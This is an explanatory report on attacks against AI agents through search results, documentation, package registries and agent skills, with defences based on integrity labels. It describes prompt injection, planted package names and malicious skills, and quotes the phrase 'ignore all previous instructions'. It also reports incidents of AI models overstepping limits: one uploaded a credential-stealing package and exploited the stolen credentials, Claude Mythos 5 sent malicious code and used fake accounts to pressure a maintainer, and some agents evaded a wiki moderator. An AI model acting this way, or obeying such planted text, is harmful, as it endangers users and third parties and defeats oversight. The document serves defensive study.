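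The researchers could reconstruct the campaign because some of the hacked servers were misconfigured and let anyone download the attackers' files. The attackers used 20,145 search phrases, including about 95% of the phrases Google listed as trending over four months. For each phrase, their software collected extracts and images from real search results, combined them into a page that looked relevant, and linked it to similar pages on the same site and other hacked sites. Search engines visited almost half of the hacked sites within four hours of the break-in and nearly 85% within a day.

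John and colleagues estimated that the campaign sent more than 81,000 people to the fake scan, based on logs from a server that redirected visitors. They extrapolated for the first 20 days, before they began monitoring. When they searched for a handful of trending terms on Google and Bing, about 36% of the result lists contained a malicious link.

In *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin studied one business that depended on this technique. Every day for most of a nine-month period in 2010 and 2011, they sent Google 218 queries about prescription drugs, such as "cialis without prescription", and collected the top 64 results for each. Their software then followed the links as a person arriving from a search would.

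In the first six months, the researchers collected 137,354 different addresses. About 32% were on hacked sites that were actively sending visitors to online pharmacies, and another 30% were blog or forum pages where spammers had posted advertisements. Only nine legitimate pharmacies appeared. These proportions don't apply to drug searches in general, because the researchers built their queries from phrases found on hacked sites.

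A hacked site showed different things to different visitors. The search engine's crawler received the original content along with links the attackers wanted to promote. Anyone who clicked on the site in the results of a drug search was redirected to an online pharmacy. Anyone who typed the address, including the site's owner, saw the normal site. The engine had therefore ranked a page that people never saw, and the owner had little reason to suspect a problem.

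Sites with a good reputation stayed infected for longer. Leontiadis and colleagues measured how many days each hacked site stayed in the search results while still redirecting people to pharmacies. The median was 17 days for sites with a PageRank of 0 on Google's public scale, and 153 days for those with 7 or more. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since highly ranked pages are slower to drop out of the results, but the more reputable sites still exposed searchers to the pharmacies for longer. University sites in the .edu domain made up 6% of the hacked sites but 35% of the total impact, a measure that counted how often a site appeared in the results and gave more weight to high positions.

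### Renting a reputation

An advertiser can get a similar benefit legally by paying a well-known site to publish its pages. For example, a coupon company that supplies a section of discount codes for a newspaper's website can outrank other coupon sites by using the rank the newspaper may have earned with its reporting. Google calls this practice "site reputation abuse". It announced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and began enforcing the policy that May. In November 2024, Google added that pages meant to exploit the host's ranking violate the policy even if the host helps produce them.

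Google's policy covers third-party pages published mainly to benefit from the host's rank, and exempts ordinary forums and comment sections. The exemption is sensible for a search engine, since many people want to find forum threads, but it means the policy doesn't cover the comment under the database manual. Even if Google demotes a newspaper's coupon section, an agent that gets the address another way will still see the newspaper's name on it.

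### Writing for AI search

Businesses now also write pages for the AI systems that read search results. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means making a page more likely to appear in an AI-generated answer. Zhang and colleagues credit Aggarwal and colleagues with defining GEO as a formal problem and with finding that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether an answer uses a page. An honest author could make the same changes to help readers, but someone can also easily add a confident tone and a few statistics to a false page.

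In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested what they call preference manipulation attacks. They showed that web pages written to promote one product and discredit its rivals could change the recommendations of AI search services, including those of Bing and Perplexity. They also describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller does better by manipulating the AI, whatever its rivals do, but the recommendations get worse for everyone if all sellers do it.

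Zhang and colleagues point out that Nestaas and colleagues supplied the content the models searched, and that GEO studies generally start from a fixed set of top search results. These experiments therefore measure how much a page can influence an answer once the AI has found it. Getting a new page found is often harder, but an attacker can avoid this problem by editing a page that already ranks well.

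### Empty and crowded topics

A page can rank highly in search more easily when few other pages cover the same topic. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put Germain first and cited a contest that did not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, while Anthropic's Claude did not present it as true.

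Nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so even a perfect ranking of the available pages would have put Germain's false page first. A top rank shows that a page matches the question better than the other pages do, which is easy when no others address it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a single page could change an AI's answer on a topic such as the side effects of aspirin, where it would have to outrank medical sites with thousands of links.

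An invented contest is harmless partly because hardly anyone asks about it. Topics that people do ask about, but that little has been written about, are more dangerous. Agents encounter many of these, such as the error message of a little-used program, the reputation of a small firm, or a rumour that began this morning. A coding agent that searches for the exact wording of an error may find only one page that contains it.

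The Pravda network is the best-known case in which this distinction matters. Its roughly 150 websites republish millions of pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages but have few human readers. Researchers have suggested that its real audience is AI systems, which might pick up the articles in training or through search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

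Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found a much lower figure. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The chatbots were most likely to refer to the network when answering narrow questions on which reliable sites had published little. The researchers conclude that gaps in available information explain the references better than successful manipulation of the models does.

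The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have promoted, so its test shows how chatbots handle the network's own subjects. In some prompts, NewsGuard also treated the false claim as true or asked the chatbot to write an article supporting it. Neither test can show whether the network's enormous output has more effect than a single page would, since one page may be enough when nobody else has covered the question. Repetition could also influence a model in other ways, for instance by making a claim seem better supported.

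Crowded topics attract more capable attackers. Leontiadis and colleagues compared drug queries by popularity. They found an average of 355 addresses of blog and forum spam per query for those with fewer than 100 searches a month, against 105 for the most popular queries. Crude spam was evidently less able to compete for popular queries, but hacked sites appeared about as often for popular queries as for obscure ones. From the least to the most popular queries, the average number of illicit pharmacies that appeared directly in the results rose from 24 to 54, while the number of health information pages fell from 13 to 6. The pharmacies targeted popular queries because more searches meant more money, so a large number of results is reassuring only if most of them come from people with no stake in the answer.

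### Hidden instructions on the open web

False claims are hard to count because someone has to check each one. Instructions aimed at AI systems are easier to count because many use stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched for 3,963 such phrases in 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After excluding tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, it found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

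Outsiders wrote surprisingly few of the instructions. The sites' own operators were responsible for 80.6%, and more than half of those were in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and a browser never displays. People who posted job adverts, product listings and similar material wrote another 17.6%. Comments and other user interactions accounted for only 220 instructions, or 1.8%, although they were spread over 81 of the 285 affected sites.

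Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 cases from two other search services and sorted them all by purpose. The largest group, 8,894 of 15,387, was meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by telling them to output random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. One site had an instruction on 540 of its pages telling AI systems that the page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other.

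Such instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, so a high-ranking page is somewhat less likely to contain one. Even some popular sites had higher rates, though, for subjects including job listings and shopping. The instructions also tend to last. Of the affected pages for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

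The researchers next had 13 models summarise a sample of 100 affected pages, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML code, which can show that a passage is hidden from human readers. This comparison makes HTML look slightly safer than it is, because the code was so long that models failed to produce a usable summary in 20% of the HTML trials. Small models reading plain text were the most vulnerable, at 8%. In 800 trials, commercial models followed the instruction 5 times and pointed it out about a quarter of the time.

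These figures suggest that any given page an agent opens is unlikely to hijack it. But they are a lower bound, because the search relied on known English phrases and would have missed subtler instructions. The archive's copy of a page would also look clean if the site showed the instruction only to AI agents, as the hacked sites showed pharmacies only to people arriving from a drug search. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. None of these figures include premise attacks, which contain no instruction to search for.

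### How much search engines filter out

Agents have good reason to keep using search engines, because most attacks on search rankings fail before any agent sees them. Search companies have fought spam for more than two decades and have far more data than any single agent. TrustRank pushed spam out of its top-ranked groups of sites using only 178 hand-picked sites. For everyday questions, such as how to boil an egg or when a museum opens, the first page of results is usually free of fraud, and an agent that ignored the ranking and picked matching pages at random would do much worse.

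Attackers have a lot to gain from drug searches. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) extended the earlier work to more than 5 million results, collected between April 2010 and September 2013. The share of results involved in redirection attacks rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, despite efforts by search engines and browser makers to stop them. People who only wanted information could meet these results too, since 75 of the 218 queries asked about things like a drug's side effects.

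Over that period, defenders cut the median time to clean up a hacked site from around 30 days to around 15. But the number of separate infections grew considerably, and faster cleaning reduces the total only if new infections don't increase by as much. Attackers also replaced simple redirects with more complicated ones, apparently in response to search engines' defences, and increasingly built shops inside the hacked sites. In the fake-antivirus campaign, the number of victims dropped sharply in early September 2010, probably because browsers had blacklisted the server that redirected them. Within days the attackers had moved the server to a new address, and the number rose again.

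A filter can remove nearly all abuse and still leave a bad page of results. If attackers create 1,000 pages for one profitable query and the search engine catches 99% of them, the remaining ten can fill the first screen if they outrank the honest pages. The same filter may therefore work very well for the egg search and badly for the drug search. The drug figures end in 2013 and come from one of the most heavily attacked trades on the web, so they aren't evidence of how often an ordinary search goes wrong today.

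The filters that worked best are also poorly suited to the newer attacks on AI search. John and colleagues caught whole campaigns by looking for groups of sites that had suddenly acquired many new pages with similar addresses and layouts, a pattern left by mass production. But Germain's hot-dog ranking was one page on a genuine personal website, and the planted restaurant tips in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were about 13 words long. To catch either, a search engine would need evidence that the contest never took place or that the restaurant doesn't exist.

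## Documentation, package registries and instructions to install

A false package name can give a stranger control of a programmer's computer, because installing a software package often means running code that its publisher wrote. Coding agents frequently take package names from documentation.

### From a manual page to running code

Suppose the manual for the database library recommends an add-on for sharing connections between programs. An agent that follows the advice goes through four steps:

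1. The agent reads the page.
2. It copies the add-on's name into an install command, or into the project's list of dependencies (the other packages the project needs).
3. A package manager, such as Python's pip, asks the registry for that name. The registry supplies a suitable version, and the package manager repeats the lookup for each of the add-on's own dependencies.
4. The package manager unpacks the files and may run a set-up script that came with them. Pip does this for packages that arrive as source code but not for ready-built ones. Even without a set-up script, the publisher's code runs once the project uses the package.

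Different people can influence each step.

| Step | Who can write there | What an agent could check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | The maker, people whose corrections it has merged, and commenters | The page's address and sometimes an author |
| Take a name from it | The same people, or nobody if the model makes the name up | Whether the registry has a package of that name |
| Look the name up | Whoever registered the name, and anyone who has stolen that account | The publisher, and the package's age and history |
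| Install and run | The publishers of the package and of everything it depends on | Whether the files match a known fingerprint or signature |

A package registry can work as designed and still deliver malware because, like a certificate authority, it records who holds each name but usually doesn't check whether the holder is honest. The library's maker may not control the package name that its own documentation recommends. A programmer typing the install command might notice a misspelling or an unfamiliar publisher, but an agent with permission to run commands can go from reading the documentation to installing the package in seconds, without anyone reviewing it.

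### The Context Hub test

Several services now collect documentation for coding agents. One of them, Context Hub, is an open-source collection of more than 1,000 documents on programming interfaces, introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Contributors submit documents as pull requests, the maintainers merge them, and agents fetch the text through an MCP server, a program that connects AI models to outside tools by a common standard. In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested what one false document could do and published the results in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* on lap-blog.pages.dev.

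Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Each guide included an invented package in its install commands and sample code, and an instruction to add the package to CLAUDE.md, the file where a project keeps standing guidance for Anthropic's coding agent. The guides therefore combined a premise attack (the false claim that the integration needs this package) with a prompt injection. Shmueli served them from a local copy of the collection, so neither reached the public one.

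The experiment tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, which are, from smallest to largest, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each model attempted each task ten times at each of four levels of effort, for a total of 240 runs, all in isolated containers. A script then searched the resulting files for the invented package's name.

| What the agent did | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the package in the code or dependency list, Plaid | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
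| Put the package in the code or dependency list, Stripe | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Wrote it into the guidance file, Plaid | 35 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Wrote it into the guidance file, Stripe | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Warned the user, Plaid | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Warned the user, Stripe | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Haiku added the fake dependency in all 80 of its runs and Sonnet in 35 of 80. Opus never did, but in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs it recorded the package in the project's guidance file. It did this in 1 of 10 Stripe runs at the lowest effort setting and in 14 of 30 at the higher ones. This may do more lasting harm than adding the dependency, because programmers normally save the guidance file with the rest of the project. A later agent would then read the false requirement as one of the project's own rules, with no sign that it came from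 a contributor to Context Hub.

In some Sonnet runs, the agent warned about the package and added it anyway. The summary at the top of Shmueli's post says the attack works "without ever warning the developer", but this is true only of Haiku.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Shmueli develops LAP, a rival to Context Hub that accepts no community contributions, and discloses this. The system prompt also required the agent to always consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps in the documentation. An agent that complied was doing what its developer asked, so the test measures how often a model departs from such instructions when the documentation looks wrong. Developers who install Context Hub may well give similar instructions, but the rates could be lower without them. The Plaid and Stripe guides also differed in structure, so the gap in their results doesn't show that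 familiar products are riskier.

The test did not cover the hardest part of the attack, which is getting a maintainer to merge the guide. Shmueli offers only indirect evidence that a maintainer would do so. Documentation pull requests were being merged within hours, while three that would have improved security had received no reviews. The test also stopped before any installation because neither package existed, and an attacker would have had to register one.

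### The Context7 flaw

An attacker didn't even need a maintainer's approval on Context7, a similar service run by Upstash. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes how anyone with a GitHub account could register a library there and write "Custom Rules" for AI assistants that looked it up. Context7 passed the rules on unchanged, through the same channel as the documentation.

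Researchers at Noma Labs registered a library with malicious rules. When an assistant asked about the library, it searched the computer for files that commonly hold passwords, sent their contents to a repository the researchers controlled, and deleted local files as a supposed clean-up. The researchers disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and released a fix on 23 February that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, did not add an entry until August. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) covers versions up to 2.1.2 and lists the severity as "medium", with a score of 6.4.

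A filter can reasonably remove a rule about collecting passwords, because no documentation needs one, but a false rule to install a helper package would look just like a legitimate one.

### Trustworthy pages with outdated names

An outsider can sometimes exploit text that a site's owner wrote in good faith. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed in September 2024. It sits at the root of a website and gives AI models a short summary and a list of links (ai.rud.is, 2026). A companion file, llms-full.txt, holds the full text of the linked pages. On software sites these files often include installation instructions.

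In 2026 researchers at Pandex checked whether the packages and web addresses in such files existed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they examined 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, one file named at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files and 237 references to missing, misspelt, moved or outdated names. One of the file totals is probably a mistake, but the other figures are compatible, since 237 references could easily be spread over 120 sites.

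The researchers registered some of the free names and uploaded packages that sent them a report when installed. According to TechRadar, a report arrived from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Tom's Hardware says the first arrived within four minutes. The researchers say that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes all installed the packages. The fastest reports may have come from security companies, which routinely install new packages to test them for malware.

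Criminals had already had the same idea. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that the researchers found a malicious package already live on npm while looking into references connected with Clerk.

A perfect record of authorship wouldn't have helped here, because the company's own staff did write the instruction. The instruction may have been right when the company published the page, but the name it recommends now belongs to somebody else.

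Dates can expose many of these cases. If a manual has recommended a package for two years and the package's first version appeared yesterday, the recommendation can't have referred to that package. An agent can get the package's date from the registry, but it would also need the date of the manual page. Site owners can more simply run a weekly script that looks up every name in their documentation.

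Few owners seem to be doing so. webhosting.today (2026) found 110 hosting companies that publish an llms.txt file and concluded that none had a control that would detect a change to it. "None" is probably too strong, because an outside auditor can see that a file has no signature but can't easily see a company's internal alerts. Still, people rarely open these files, so they are less likely to report a mistake in one than on the home page.

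Placeholders cause the same problem less obviously. Programmers often fill in examples with a made-up web address, assuming that nobody owns it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found such domains in 349 AI agent skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The domains sent some visitors to scams. Standards bodies reserved addresses such as example.com decades ago for safe use in examples.

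### Names that models invent

A language model can also invent a plausible package name that appears in no documentation. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked every package the code called for. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to the best current models, which make fewer such mistakes and can look up a name before using it.

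An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if models keep inventing it. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker can collect these names by asking a model ordinary programming questions, then register the common ones. An agent that checks whether the package exists will then find that it does.

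### Skills that change after approval

After a reviewer approves harmless text, its author can change what the text leads to. The security firm AIR demonstrated this with a skill, a bundle of instructions for an agent, and published the experiment on 22 June 2026 as *The Story of Skills*. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and the traces left on GitHub.

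The skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to design a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It contained no malicious code. Its opening steps told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the online documentation, to treat that documentation as the final authority, and not to bother the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new product. The only thing wrong was the link, which led to stitch-design.ai, a domain AIR owned, instead of Stitch's actual site on a Google domain.

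AIR then built a reputation for the skill. It sent a pull request to a popular collection of 156 skills on GitHub, which the maintainers merged after a few days. According to The Hacker News (2026), the collection had around 36,000 stars (GitHub users' marks of approval), and the new skill could now display them as its own, even though most had been given to the collection before it included AIR's skill. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers, who were unlikely to read its files.

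Automatic scanners also approved the skill. They examined its files but not the linked page, which at that stage was Stitch's genuine documentation. One scanner's report, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), is still public. On 23 April, it rated the skill "SAFE" and described AIR's address as "the vendor's domain". The scanner had detected that the agent would download software from that address, and its only error was about who owned it.

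Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with one that directed agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. By AIR's count, repeated in its *Plugin4Shell*, more than 26,000 agents were affected. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and The Hacker News notes that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. There is better evidence for the method than for the scale. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past several of the same scanners by adjusting the skills until they passed.

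Using more scanners may not solve the problem, because they may not agree on what to look for. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills or passages that at least one of them had flagged. A project that rejected everything flagged by any scanner would reject a lot of honest work and would still have accepted AIR's skill.

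Criminals also use delayed changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied popular skills and later added code that steals passwords. One family of copies had been downloaded 1.7 million times by August 2026. Attackers may also be able to take over existing skills instead of publishing new ones. In work it calls SkillJacking, AIR reports that it could take over the repositories behind 925 skills already used by 134,000 agents, again by its own count.

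### Worms in package registries

Malware that steals a publisher's password can use it to publish more malware. A program that spreads by itself in this way is a worm, and on a package registry it works as follows:

1. A programmer or an agent installs an infected version of a package.
2. The infected code searches the computer for credentials that allow someone to publish packages.
3. It uses them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages.
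4. Projects that depend on those packages install the new versions, and the process repeats.

The first large case was Shai-Hulud, which spread through npm in September 2025 and compromised more than 500 packages, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The compromised packages had good reputations, long histories and the right names, so checks for newly registered names would not have caught them. Checking the publisher's account would not have helped either, because the account was genuine but someone else was using it.

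More recent attacks have targeted coding agents. In June 2026, Ars Technica reported that attackers had planted a self-replicating password stealer in 73 packages in Microsoft's repositories, built to run as soon as an AI agent opened them. In November, AIR described a campaign it named TrojanPony, which hid malware in copies of popular coding skills. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026) that the malware stole programmers' credentials, then infected their other projects, and that it affected 487 GitHub repositories.

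### Pinning, waiting and signing

Package managers offer several protections, each of which secures a different part of the chain.

Pinning means fixing the exact version to install. Somebody might be able to replace the files behind a version number, so a stricter pin also records their hash. A lockfile pins all of a project's dependencies, direct and indirect, by listing the chosen version of each, normally with a hash. If a worm publishes a new version of a dependency, a project that installs strictly from its lockfile keeps using the old one.

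A lockfile doesn't verify that the first version was safe. If an agent adds a malicious package, the package manager records the malware's hash and checks later installs against it, so the same malware passes every time. Pins also have to change eventually, because old versions have security flaws of their own. A pin on a skill's files wouldn't have stopped AIR's experiment, since the files never changed. To stop it, the skill's author would have had to include a copy of the documentation, or the agent would have had to refuse to follow the link.

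Pinning also works only if the software checks that the files it receives match the pin. In September 2026, AIR reported that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not do this. A marketplace would review a plugin and record the hash of the approved commit, a saved state of the project's files. The agent's software requested that commit but never confirmed that it had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, in one variant by naming a branch to look like the hash. The marketplaces could not fully fix this, so users had to update their agents. AIR sells a product that it says was unaffected.

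A waiting period helps because defenders discover many malicious versions quickly. Some package managers, such as pnpm, can refuse any version younger than a chosen age. If defenders removed 90% of malicious versions within three days, a three-day wait would avoid that 90%, but it would also delay urgent security fixes by three days unless someone made an exception. If everyone waited, there would be fewer victims to notice an attack, although security companies' scanners would still examine new versions. Attackers can also leave their code inactive until the wait is over, much as AIR left its link harmless until people had installed the skill.

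Trusted publishing deals with stolen credentials. Under the older method, a publisher keeps a long-lived password or token, often on a laptop where a worm can find it. With trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023 and npm in 2025, the publisher tells the registry which automated build process may release the package. When that process runs, it receives a credential that expires within minutes. Trusted publishing would have removed much of what the Shai-Hulud worm searched for. It doesn't help if the attacker can change the project's code or its build process, because the registry will then accept the malicious release as genuine. Attackers can also use trusted publishing for their own packages.

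An attestation is a signed statement that binds a file to the party or process that produced it. For a package, it typically records which repository and commit the files came from, so anyone can compare the package with its public source code and detect whether the publisher uploaded something different. It gives no assurance about the source code itself, so a package that a criminal builds from their own repository can have a valid attestation.

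An attestation is more useful when the agent knows which repository to expect. If Stripe's packages always come from Stripe's repositories, an agent could reject a supposed Stripe helper from anywhere else. Context Hub had no comparable check, so contributors could label their own documents as official. Shmueli recommends requiring them to prove control of the company's domain first. A rule like this for packages would also exclude useful ones by independent programmers, who write a large share of the software on npm and PyPI.

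The most effective combination for a coding agent is probably to install existing dependencies only from the lockfile and have a person approve each new package. Agents install known packages far more often than they add new ones, so this shouldn't require many interruptions. But the person needs to see the package's publisher, its age and where the agent found the name, or they will soon start approving packages out of habit.

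### Agents as contributors

Agents can also write to the sources that other agents read. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded its moderator's attempts to remove them. That is roughly 170 to 200 edits a day. A small site that relies on volunteer moderators is unlikely to have enough of them to review edits at that rate.

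In a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a model under evaluation uploaded a package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems fetched it. The law firm Lowenstein points out that the model didn't reach those systems and had no information about them. They retrieved the package during their routine work. One was a security company's scanner, which installed the package to test it for malware. The package's code sent the company's credentials to a place the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI later removed the package automatically. A scanner has to run suspicious code to see what it does, so it needs to be isolated from anything valuable.

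Another model targeted a maintainer's decision about what to merge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked at least as often after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

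People had used the same tactic before. In 2022, several accounts complained to the volunteer who maintained xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, that the project was moving too slowly and needed another maintainer. A contributor known as Jia Tan became a maintainer and in 2024 added a hidden way to break into computers that used the tool. Many researchers believe that the same people were behind all the accounts. That campaign took more than two years. An agent can open accounts and write convincing complaints in an afternoon, while volunteers have no more time than before to check who sent them.

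## Integrity labels that follow text through an agent

A programmer who has to approve a new package needs to know where the agent found its name. Before asking for approval, the agent may have copied the name from a comment into a summary and then into a plan, so a record of the name's source has to stay attached to it. Computer security has had a method for this since the 1970s. Software gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records how far outsiders could have influenced it, and computes a new label whenever it combines or rewrites data. The label determines which actions the data may influence.

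### Biba's rule

Kenneth Biba set out the classic rules in 1977. Biba's model sorts programs and data into ordered levels of integrity. In the strict version, a program can't read data from a level below its own or write to a level above it, which would stop a trusted agent from opening almost any web page. A more practical variant, called low-water-mark, lets a program read anything but drops it to the level of the least trustworthy data it has read. For an agent, this comes down to two rules:

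label of a result = lowest label among everything that went into it

an action may go ahead only if the label of the decision ≥ the level the action requires

In the database example, suppose the programmer's request has label 3, the maker's manual has label 2 and a stranger's comment has label 1. Telling the programmer something requires level 1, and installing a package requires level 2.

| What the agent has read | Label of its next decision | May report to the programmer | May install a package |
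|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The request and the manual | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The request, the manual and the comment | 1 | Yes | No |

The last row applies even if the agent dismissed the comment and wants to install the package that the manual recommends. The agent decided after reading a stranger's text, so the stranger may have influenced the decision. The rule doesn't imply that the comment is false, and it also blocks an agent that has just read an accurate correction.

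### Why a summary inherits every label

In ordinary software, a programmer can often work out which inputs affect an output. But a language model computes each word from its whole context, and nobody has a dependable way to tell which parts mattered. For example, a comment might persuade a model to leave a warning out of its summary, and the summary would contain none of the comment's wording. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give each response the combined label of every message and tool description the model received.

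A less strict approach looks for copied text. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records short stretches of text from each source and searches for them in the agent's later actions. In the paper's tests, rewriting a tool's parameters got past the check. The system also blocked something in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work involves a lot of copying.

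Inheriting every label avoids the first problem but quickly lowers integrity labels. If each page independently has a one-in-five chance of containing a stranger's text, roughly the share in Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's study, an agent that has read ten pages has only an 11% chance of having a context free of such text.

Secrecy labels have the same problem in the other direction. Under a rule Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, a file takes on the highest secrecy level of anything open at the same time. If someone looks up a word while writing a secret report, the dictionary becomes secret too, and people without clearance can no longer use it.

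Researchers have tried to make the rule less wasteful. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies which messages affected a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages, because the model didn't see the others when writing it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL and FIDES, two of the best-known label systems for agents, are designed to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Both build on Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023, in which one model plans and calls tools while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

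CaMeL completes the plan before anything from outside arrives:

1. A model that sees the user's request, but no outside data, writes a plan as a short program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the programming language as a restricted subset of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The quarantined model extracts particular values, such as a date or a name, from the text they return.
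3. Each value keeps a record of where it came from.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy.

A comment can't add a step to a plan that already exists, which rules out most prompt injection, but it could still supply a value that the plan uses. If the plan is to read the manual page, extract the name of the recommended package and install it, the quarantined model might extract the name of the commenter's package. CaMeL would stop the installation only if the policy rejected names from that part of the page.

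CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A rival team, Wang, Li and Tian (2026), ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*. No attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 53% of the tasks, compared with 79% for an undefended agent, and took about nine times as long. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it completed none, probably because the right next step often depended on what the agent had just read. The two teams' undefended agents also scored differently on AgentDojo, so some of the gap between their CaMeL results comes from their set-ups.

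### FIDES: hiding text behind variables

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It uses two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, and treats anything derived from both as untrusted. Each field in a tool's result can have its own label. If a field would lower the label of the agent's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

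Suppose the page-reading tool returned the manual text and the comments as separate fields. The planning model would see the manual text, with a variable name such as "comment_1" in place of each comment. It could put that name in a message to the programmer, and the software would insert the comment's text when sending it. It could also have a quarantined model summarise the comments, and the summary would be another untrusted variable. The planning model could read a comment itself if necessary, but its context would then become untrusted and FIDES would refuse consequential actions such as installing a package.

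Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against a basic agent. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and these still succeeded because the planning model could choose to open the variables. Enforcing the rules on actions reduced the number to zero. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

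| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with labels and rules | FIDES with labels and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

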